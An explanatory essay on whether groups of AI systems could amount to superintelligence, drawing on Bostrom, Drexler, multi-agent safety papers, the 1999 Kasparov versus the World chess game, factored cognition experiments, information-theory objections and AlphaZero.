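# Can many AI systems working together amount to superintelligence?

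## What it would mean for many AI systems together to be superintelligent

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field that people care about. Many AI systems together might be superintelligent if they worked together so well that the group outperformed any person, company or research field, even though each system was perhaps no better than a good human expert, but most writing on the subject describes a single machine. Researchers disagree about whether such a group could gain a new kind of ability or would only do familiar work faster and with fewer mistakes.

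The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk because developers mostly test AI models one at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that most AI safety methods were developed with a single powerful system in mind. If a group of models can do things that none of them can do alone, each model may pass its tests even though the group is dangerous. The paper adds that people might not immediately notice that a network of AI systems had reached general intelligence.

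The obvious remedy, though an awkward one, is to test the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the systems in the configuration their users will deploy, then letting them interact over many rounds in a closed environment. Failures that arise from interaction take time to build up, and a list of questions and answers will generally miss them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two AI systems can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair once they exchange messages, so certifying each part does not always certify the whole. The proof does not show how common such pairs are, and it concerns safety, not ability.

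A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about a short word, and its context is the text it can consider at one time. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as running a program or searching the web, reading the result and choosing again. A component is one model, or one call to it, that serves as part of a larger system called an aggregate. The aggregate combines its components' outputs through voting, messages, shared files or a coordinator. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A checker is a procedure that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A software test suite can serve as a checker, and so can Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

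### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compared its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals, which in practice cannot do intellectual tasks that humans can.

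The phrase "any current cognitive system" sets a high standard for collective superintelligence because it includes today's companies, universities and governments. A large firm does not qualify merely because it outperforms each of its employees. Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century and remarked that present-day humanity might already come close if the baseline were the Pleistocene. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives rough numbers for a similar standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It may be one mind or a collective of millions of instances.

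*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, concludes that a single fast mind (the speed form) can do anything a collective with the same total thinking power can, at least as well. It lists three handicaps of the collective form. The task has to split into parts that members can do in parallel, the members have to spend effort communicating, and no part gets done sooner than one member can do it. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people at ordinary speed find it only somewhat sooner than one. The guide considers one possible counterexample, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but rejects it because a fast mind could adopt different approaches at different times.

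I would not call that reply decisive, since a mind may be unable to shake off its own habits however long it runs.

Anyone who claims that a group of AI systems has a special ability should show that a single member, given as much computing power as the whole group, could not match it.

Which form of superintelligence arrives first may matter less for risk than it seems. Bostrom distinguished a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it can do by first building something better. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others.

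### Speed, reliability, breadth and new ability

A group of AI systems can be faster, more reliable or broader in its abilities than any one member. It can also succeed at a task that no single member could do with any amount of resources. Only this second kind of improvement counts here as a qualitatively new capability, because the first kind extends or improves what a single member already does.

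Suppose a company has 1,000 supplier contracts, each specifying one payment, and wants to know the total. Its language model can fit 50 contracts into its context, and can read them and add up their payments in a single call.

Twenty calls running at once get through the pile in about the time of one call. This gains only speed, since running the calls one after another would produce the same twenty subtotals. Suppose the model misreads one figure in ten, so the company has three calls read every contract and takes the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least two of the three readings are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. However, copies of one model often make the same mistake. If a smudged 7 looks like a 1 to all three, voting won't correct the error.

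Some of the contracts turn out to be in Japanese, which the model cannot read, so the company adds a second model that can. This gives the system more breadth, because the two models together cover every contract, though one of them can still handle each contract alone.

No single call can produce the grand total, however, because a call can process at most 50 of the 1,000 contracts, and giving it more time or repeating it doesn't change that. Twenty calls can easily report a subtotal each, and one more can add the subtotals. By the definition above, the aggregate therefore has a qualitatively new capability.

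But a single agent that writes each subtotal to a file before opening the next batch can work out the total alone, so what looked like a new ability is only a gain in speed. Whether a team appears to have a new ability therefore depends largely on which single component it is compared with. A team can easily outperform one model call with a short context. A harder and more informative test is to compare it with one agent that has the same tools and may use as much compute as the whole team.

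It also makes more sense to read "at any budget" as any budget that somebody could actually fund. A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing, including a proof of an unsolved theorem. With unlimited tries and a checker to recognise the proof, one component would in principle succeed at nearly anything short enough to write down. Taken literally, the definition would therefore leave almost nothing for groups to add. If the budget has to be realistic, whether a group does something new or only more of the same depends partly on cost.

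### Who expects what

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave an early and thorough account of superintelligence without a single superintelligent agent. He called it Comprehensive AI Services. Each AI system performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and complex services are built by combining simpler ones, including some that coordinate the others. The whole system is general because one of its services is developing new services, so when a skill is missing, the system can produce a component that has it. AI research is itself a collection of tasks that can be automated, so the technology could improve itself step by step without any one program rewriting its own code.

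Four years after the report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its abstract model fitted events quite well, although language models had developed in ways far from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and so leaving readers with the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. This matters for groups of AI systems because, if the translator, the designer and the coordinator are all the same underlying model with different instructions, the group has less variety to draw on than Drexler's picture suggests.

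Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans routinely do. They argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of lesser agents with complementary skills that hand work to one another. In their account, this could happen without anyone planning it. A top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and then need ways to connect them.

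Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the coordinator writes the summary. They say the group has a capability that no member holds, but in this example that is true only because each agent lacks the others' tools. A single agent with the search engine, document parser and code interpreter might well write the report alone. Their proposed test for recognising a patchwork AGI is more demanding, because it requires a network to routinely solve tasks that no single member can solve, across a wide enough range of fields.

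Genewein and colleagues extend the idea from AGI to superintelligence. They list four routes to it: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and the formation of "group agents" such as fully automated corporations. They note that running more copies of a model makes no individual copy more intelligent, but the copies may staff a far more capable organisation. They say that billions of human-level systems running much faster than people would almost certainly count as superintelligence. They consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical language models achieves more than the sum of its members' separate work.

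The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, see near-identical members as the problem. They expect deep intellectual breakthroughs to come from teams of AI agents that think differently. Such a team explores more possible solutions and is slower to settle on a misleading answer. Some members can also take big risks while others stay careful, which is hard for a single researcher to do. In one of their examples, an influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. The correct bacterial explanation survived because a few dissenters kept working on it.

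The paper's evidence comes from human science and from formal models of group search, so applying it to AI is an inference. The paper argues that the evidence transfers well, because the benefits of variety come from the structure of hard problems and AI agents avoid the personal friction that makes disagreement difficult for people. It gives mixed advice on how to get that variety. It warns that a model told to criticise itself will generally still have the gaps that caused its error, but it also credits teams built from one model with the benefits of diversity, for example when one copy is prompted to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. By the paper's own reasoning, models with different training data or architectures are the safer choice, because their mistakes are least likely to coincide.

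Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap in intelligence to be social, as they believe earlier leaps were, and to involve people as well as machines. They reject the idea of a single giant mind. According to them, even a single reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem by generating arguments among several perspectives, and amplifying this internal conversation improves accuracy. If they are right, the line between one component and an aggregate is less clear than the definitions imply.

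Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of what is coming. *Superminds Test* (2026) reports experiments in which the agents on Moltbook failed to outperform individual frontier models on complex reasoning, rarely pieced together information that was spread among them, and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts received no reply. Because the agents hardly interacted, these results are a weak test of what an organised group could do, but they do count against the hope that ability will emerge just from having many agents.

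Others expect superintelligence to require a better single mind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will not scale to superintelligence and that it will come from a different, brain-like kind of AI. He estimated that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagreed. The companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open whether language models will get there. Its page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* stresses the qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees and warns that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

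*Are corporations superintelligent* argues that working as a group doesn't necessarily raise the quality of thinking. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into many human-sized pieces. But ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein did. Nobody can run this thought experiment, and it doesn't rule out superintelligence in a group of Einsteins. It is also narrower than the doubt that any amount of computation can yield more information than went in, which would apply to large single models as much as to teams.

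The chimpanzee comparison does not settle the matter either. The companion site cites the moon landing as proof of what human intelligence can do despite its limits. No number of chimpanzees would have got there, which is the argument for quality, but the landing also took many people working together.

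## What groups of people show: a chess match and the growth of science

It is usually hard to measure how much thinking in a group adds, but chess makes it easier than most fields do because every move is recorded and computers can now play some endings perfectly. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. He won after 62 moves and four months.

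### Kasparov versus the World

Kasparov played White and moved every other day. Four players aged 14 to 19 coached the World Team, and each recommended a reply. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), the recommendations appeared at three in the afternoon along with Kasparov's move, and people could vote until nine the next morning. Under the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), voters could back a coach's move or propose their own, and the move with the most votes was played.

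According to Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, some 50,000 people voted at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Many were weak players, and on one turn 2.4 per cent of the votes went to illegal moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), an account from inside the team, estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered on an online forum, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts.

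Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach and the US women's champion, did most to organise them. Most of the other experts ignored the forum, but Krush read it closely and put up with the insults. She built a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. The tree kept people from wasting time on lines of play that somebody had already refuted. Much stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began to send her their ideas.

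Krush's own account of the game describes several moves that one person thought of and others tested or improved. She found the game's most admired move, a queen move on turn 10 that nobody had played in a recorded game, while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. She showed it to her trainers, posted it on the forum and told a fellow coach about it, and it narrowly won the vote. The rook move on turn 15 was the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman's idea. On turn 16 Khalifman corrected her assessment of one line by email and nudged her towards a better one. From move 10 to move 50 the team played whatever Krush recommended.

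The game was very close. Nielsen reports that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning. When only seven pieces remained, the position was a theoretical draw, so the World would have drawn if it had made no further mistakes. It lost the draw on move 54 by pushing a pawn. Marko and Haworth report that a queen move would probably have held the draw, which later computer analysis confirmed. They also report that the pawn push gave Kasparov a forced win 83 moves long. Kasparov's analysis immediately after the game didn't find this win.

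Krush and the forum, the best-organised part of the team, recommended the pawn push that lost the game. Another coach, the 16-year-old French grandmaster Étienne Bacrot, worked separately and had recommended the queen move that would have drawn, but the voters followed Krush and the forum.

Four moves later, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation and a weaker move won the vote. The position was already lost, but the result caused great bitterness. By then, team members had also stopped trusting the vote count. One of them, Martin Sims, had shown that he alone could supply 5 per cent of the vote for a move.

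### What the vote added

Voting filtered out bad moves well. A typical chess position has around thirty legal moves. If half the voters pick at random and the other half split evenly between two good moves, each good move gets more than 25 per cent of the vote and each bad one less than 2 per cent. Thousands of beginners therefore do little harm if their mistakes are scattered, but a great deal if one bad move attracts many people.

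This nearly happened in a later and larger game. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with a team of more than 143,000 in May 2025. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the team avoided it by only 700 votes. Carlsen said afterwards that the team had played very soundly, though perhaps not chosen the most enterprising options. A vote can easily produce that sort of chess, but it can't produce a new idea unless somebody first suggests one.

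A bigger crowd also doesn't reliably play better. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024, and that Carlsen drew a crowd game in 2002, at age 11, and won another in 2014. The games differed in format, coaching and opponent, so we can't infer a trend from them.

Nielsen concludes from the 1999 game that the World Team was stronger than any of its members, and that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond the reach of any one of them. The first claim is plausible, but testing it would require one strong member to play Kasparov alone with the same day per move, the same books and the same computers, and nobody played that game. The comparison matters because slow play may itself have helped the World Team. A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay said he struggled in slow games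 against opponents he could beat blindfold at normal speed, because they had time to look things up and move the pieces around. He thought three ordinary grandmasters analysing together would be favourites against Kasparov at one move a day. If he is right, the World Team's result owed a lot to slow play, something to teamwork, and very little to most of its roughly 50,000 members.

Kasparov also had help from human advisers and a chess program, and he read the World team's forum during the game.

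### Science and the cultural ratchet

A scientific field surpasses one person by far more than any group of chess players surpasses a single player. No individual could work out modern medicine from scratch, or design a jet engine and also make the alloys for it.

Part of the explanation is division of labour. A metallurgist and a heart surgeon each need many years of training, and few people have time for both. Written records let people use a result without meeting its author, even after the author has died. Criticism removes errors that the person who made them can't see. On move 19 of the Kasparov game, the forum found a flaw in the analysis by a Russian grandmasters' school, although most forum members were much weaker players. Finally, each generation starts from what the last one left, so small gains add up over centuries even if nobody gets any cleverer.

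Evans and colleagues build their case for social superintelligence on this history. They claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thinking rather than upgrading individual brains. Primate intelligence, they write, grew with the size of social groups. Language then produced what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which knowledge builds up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct the whole. Writing, law and bureaucracy extended it. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

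The primate example doesn't support their argument. They cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links larger groups to larger brains, so on that account individual brains did improve. Language presumably needed a suitable brain as well, since chimpanzees live in groups and have no comparable ratchet. Their argument is much stronger from the invention of writing onwards, because what humanity can do has changed enormously in the past five thousand years while human brains have changed little.

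It is less clear that the group itself does the thinking. Einstein took about eight years to reach general relativity, and he could not have done it without a kind of geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed and written down decades earlier. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him towards it. But Einstein had the idea for the theory himself, and others could then learn it. Much of science is like this. The group supplies the earlier work and checks the result, while one person or a few people have the idea.

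The scribe is a weak counterexample. A patient official with all the tablets could have added up the grain, much as a single agent could total the 1,000 contracts in the earlier example. The scribe's ignorance of economics doesn't mean that what the system did was too complex for a human to understand, since Evans and colleagues can explain it in a sentence.

Mathematics has a better example in the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, in articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Individual mathematicians could understand each step, but no one could have produced the whole proof in a working life. For people, producing it as a group counts as a qualitatively new capability, because no amount of money can give one mathematician another five hundred years to work. A computer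 program doesn't age, so a single AI agent that kept good notes might not face the same limit. We therefore can't tell from human history whether AI systems would need a group for work of this size.

### Splitting hard thinking into small pieces

Carmakers divide the job of building an electric car into parts such as the battery, the steering and the safety tests, then keep dividing until each piece suits one worker, who may have little idea how it fits into the rest. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans use this example in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* to introduce factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking in the same way. Each piece has to be self-contained, so someone who solves one piece of a physics problem should not need to see the whole problem or even know that it is about physics. This is much stricter than what ordinary teamwork requires, since everybody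 on an ordinary team knows what the team is trying to do.

AI alignment researchers became interested in this question because it is easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. Developers could train a model to imitate this short work and then combine many copies of the model. The plan is worthwhile only if the combined copies can match systems built in other ways.

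In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) describes an idealised version. In this version, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could consult the machine himself. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

If every Hugh passes his question on, nobody does any work. One reply to Christiano's post describes a strategy that avoids this. Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and sees that he could do it if he had three smaller results, called lemmas, so he sends each lemma to a separate copy of himself. Each copy proves its lemma if it is easy and splits it again if it is hard. Proofs go back to whichever copy sent out the lemma, until the first Hugh can put the whole proof together. This wastes effort because copies on different branches can't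 see each other and may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Another reader asked what a ten-level tree of this kind could do if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass each other references to longer material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, who would do about three million years of work in total. The reader objected that one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

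That objection is serious because extra workers don't help if the problem contains a step that no one can understand in a day. Somebody near the top also has to understand enough of the physics to ask the right questions.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a research organisation, tested parts of the idea on people. In its relay experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles by writing code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

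Goldhaber and Owain Evans had expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could get through 32 problems in 48 hours. The comparison is rough because they ran no proper solo trial and 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer. The players were also new to the format and might have improved with practice.

One player recalled spending the whole turn reading ten pages of notes. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain, with 41 players, made substantial progress but never fixed a mistake in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too short for a player to both understand the program and find the bug.

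Ought (2020) then tried a design closer to HCH, in which no judge saw the whole argument. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

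Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim were right 55 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 65 per cent with one layer of evidence and 69 per cent with two. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best way to combine the judgments after seeing the results, separately for each depth. Other reasonable settings gave 55 or 59 per cent with two layers. Ought found no clear difference between one layer and two, a disappointing result for a theory that relies on deep trees.

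At its best setting, the two-layer method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. A rule that every step must pass is likely to reject true claims. If each sound step had an independent one-in-five chance of being wrongly rejected, a sound argument with four steps would pass only about 41 per cent of the time.

Splitting the task caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations described the characters as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the full review could tell that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and no short quotation contained it. The experts who built the arguments had read the whole review, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of factored cognition, which is finding a good way to divide a problem that nobody has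 solved.

Both experiments found that someone who sees only a piece of the work may not be able to tell that the piece is wrong, a problem that is easy to overlook in HCH. Neither experiment refutes the hypothesis, because the trees were shallow and the workers inexperienced.

### Head count, time and records

Sceptics of HCH doubt that a committee of average people could replace John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing, any more than the ten thousand average physicists could replace Einstein. They think a committee's intelligence rises slowly with its size, if at all. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other grows much faster than the committee, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. A hierarchy cuts the number of conversations, but each manager then works from summaries, which can leave out the kind of scattered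 evidence that Ought's judges missed.

In principle, a group can always do at least as well as its best member by giving that person the whole job and not interfering. This argument works for committees but not for factored cognition, which needs the group to succeed without any member doing a large share of the thinking.

Defenders reply that adding time helps more than adding people. A hundred exceptional researchers with a thousand years might solve problems that a much larger committee could not solve in a year, because they could learn new fields, abandon bad approaches and return to old notes. This is persuasive, and it fits the history of science better than a giant committee does. But it also supports giving one good mind more time, so it doesn't show that the hundred are needed.

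Records help only if people have time to read them. A scientist typically spends two decades in education before adding anything to the record. Ought's relay players had ten minutes and Christiano's workers have a day. This difference in time probably explains much of why knowledge accumulates in science but didn't in the relay, even though the players left notes.

### How copies of a model differ from people

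Copies of an AI model start with identical skills, so they don't bring one another different knowledge, as Speelman and Khalifman did for Krush. Evans and colleagues describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social thinking. A single model therefore starts with much of what people get from the cultural ratchet by belonging to a civilisation, and a second copy doesn't add it again.

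Agents are easy to copy, which removes one of the relay's worst burdens. A human newcomer has to read the notes, but Evans and colleagues point out that an agent can split into two versions in the middle of a task, and if both keep its working text, neither has to catch up. When the branches finish, some agent still has to read and reconcile what they all found. Fast messages help with this only up to the limit of that agent's context.

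Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Forty-one different people missed the same line of code in the relay, and copies of one model are even less likely to catch what the others overlooked. The World Team had a drawing move available on turn 54 because Bacrot judged the position differently from Krush. If all four coaches had been copies of Krush, they would probably all have recommended the pawn push.

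## AlphaZero and the objection that computation adds no information

Some people go further than the objection about shared blind spots and argue that a computer can only rearrange the information it receives. On this view, a thousand calls to a model can't yield more information about a question than its training data and prompt contain, however anyone combines the answers. Extra data adds only the information it contains, so extra calls or input can never bring a more than proportional gain, and ordinary models can't be combined into a superintelligence.

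*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) quotes another researcher who compared any program that learns better than chance without specific information about its problem to a perpetual motion machine. The paper traces the underlying idea to Léon Brillouin, a pioneer of information theory, who wrote that computing machines transform known information in valuable ways but create no new information. The objection is serious because it rests on correct theorems.

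### Three theorems about information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the suit of a card from a shuffled pack has two. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. If Y is the card's suit and X is its colour, the mutual information is one bit. The data processing inequality states that for any procedure g,

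I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

However long a computer works on the word "red", it can't find out whether the card is a heart or a diamond.

The proof is short. Write Z for g(X). There are two ways to count the information that X and Z together carry about Y, depending on which of them we look at first, and they must agree:

I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z).

The bar means "given that we already know". Someone who has X learns nothing more about Y from Z, because Z came from X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(Y; Z) is at most I(Y; X). The proof also covers procedures that make random choices, as language models do, provided the randomness has nothing to do with Y. It holds whether g is one model call or a million agents debating for a year, as long as X includes everything the models learned in training and they observe nothing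 new.

Mutual information needs a probability distribution, and it is hard to say what distribution a mathematical proof comes from. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because it applies to single objects. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny complexity, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the bound that corresponds to the data processing inequality:

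K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a fixed constant. The reason is that "print x, then run f on it" is itself a program that prints f(x). The running time appears nowhere in the bound. Applying f a million times in a row adds only about twenty bits, which is roughly what it takes to write down the number of repetitions.

Dembski and Marks apply the idea to search. They imagine a combination lock with five wheels and 100,000 settings. Eight different guesses have a 0.00008 probability of opening it, which they express as a difficulty of 13.6 bits, about as hard as predicting 14 coin tosses. If the guesser learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 settings remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. They call the five-bit difference active information. Their "conservation of information" is the claim that no search beats blind guessing on average unless it uses such information about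 the problem, and they credit the programmer with supplying it.

They also calculate that repeated guessing brings diminishing returns, since 1,024 random guesses are worth only one bit more than 512. The returns diminish because they are measured in bits, so the calculation gives the objection little support. When the target is rare, doubling the number of guesses doubles the chance of success, which is the more useful measure in practice. A logarithm turns each doubling into one extra bit.

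This argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem states that any two search methods perform equally well when we average over all possible problems. For example, if a separate roll of the dice sets the height of every point in a landscape, the heights we have seen don't help us predict the rest, so walking uphill is no better than wandering about. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, extend the argument by asking how hard it is to find a good search method. Mind Matters (2025) gives Dembski's plain-language version, an Easter egg hunt in which a guide helps by calling "warmer" or "colder" but had to get that information from somewhere.

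Dembski was affiliated with the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, so his critics come mostly from evolutionary biology. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, reply that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. The average that Dembski and his co-authors use includes "searches" that move toward lower fitness or ignore fitness.

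Felsenstein and English illustrate this with a stretch of DNA 1,000 bases long. Each sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. A simple "bug" starts at random and moves to its fittest neighbour. After one move, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have found the best sequence.

This advantage disappears at a matched budget, because a blind searcher who examined 3,001 sequences, as the bug does, would have the same chance. The argument is much stronger when the landscape is smooth. If there are no false peaks, the bug can reach the best sequence within 49 moves from any of about 10¹⁰⁷ starting points, examining only about 147,000 sequences on the way. A blind search of that many sequences would have a far smaller chance of finding the best one. Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics makes real landscapes fairly smooth, because distant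 parts of a system usually affect each other only weakly.

Dembski and Marks can answer that smoothness is itself information, which something had to supply. Felsenstein and English would leave the question of what supplied it to cosmologists. The answer makes little difference to what AI can do, since a program can exploit a regular world wherever the regularity came from.

### How AlphaZero learned

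Chess is a good test of the objection because its rules settle who has won but contain no advice on how to win. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules, without any human games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had already learned Go the same way. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero's first moves were completely random, and that after training it won 100 games to zero against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

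*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero works. A neural network reads a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a number, v, which estimates the result of the game. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The program then picks a move at random, with probabilities π proportional to how often the simulations chose each move.

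AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules score the result z as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises errors in the network's prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the proportions the search produced. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games.

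The network can improve without a teacher because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training makes the network reproduce in one call roughly what the search found with 800 simulations, so the next search starts from better guesses. The rules determine whether a position is checkmate regardless of what the network expected, so training can correct the network's errors.

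Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train each network for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake a leading program | Result of a 100-game match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
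| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

The match conditions may have slightly favored AlphaZero, because Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on every move and couldn't save time for hard ones. But Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so the result still clearly shows that AlphaZero was superhuman. Silver and colleagues found that during training AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each of them frequently. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong.

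AlphaZero started with slightly more than the rules. Its designers matched the network's inputs to the grid of the board, scaled the randomness in its play to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long chess and shogi games as draws. They also designed the learning method, which took years of research. None of this gave the program the relative values of the pieces, such as a rook being worth more than a bishop.

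By this report's definitions, one call to the network is a component and the search is an aggregate of several hundred calls. Silver and colleagues suggest that many imperfect evaluations can produce a good judgment because AlphaZero averages them along a line of play, so their errors tend to cancel. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass a single value up the tree, so the worst error can be passed up too. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

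Training then built much of this gain from combining calls into the network itself. Each call to the trained network is better because it reflects the results of millions of earlier searches.

### Why the theorems still hold

AlphaZero is consistent with all three theorems. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the learning method in a short program. A program containing both, together with the random numbers used in training, outputs the finished network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is small even though it has tens of millions of parameters.

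The data processing inequality uses Shannon's measure of information, which gives an even stranger result. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so someone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about it in Shannon's sense. By this measure, a beginner who has just read the rules knows as much about good chess as the world champion.

Information in that sense can't be what limits ability, because both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could play perfectly with a short program that tries every continuation to the end of the game and works backwards. *Learning to Play* puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish would need more than 10³¹ years to visit each one once.

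Factoring is a simpler example of the same gap. Suppose somebody secretly picks two prime numbers and announces their product, 8,051. The product fixes the two primes, since every whole number has only one set of prime factors. An observer who knows the product therefore has all the Shannon information about the primes, and working out that they are 83 and 97 adds none. The same is true of a 600-digit product, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that. Anyone who found them would have something of great value that contained, by Shannon's measure, no new information. Mathematical axioms likewise already determine their theorems, including those that AI systems proved in 2026.

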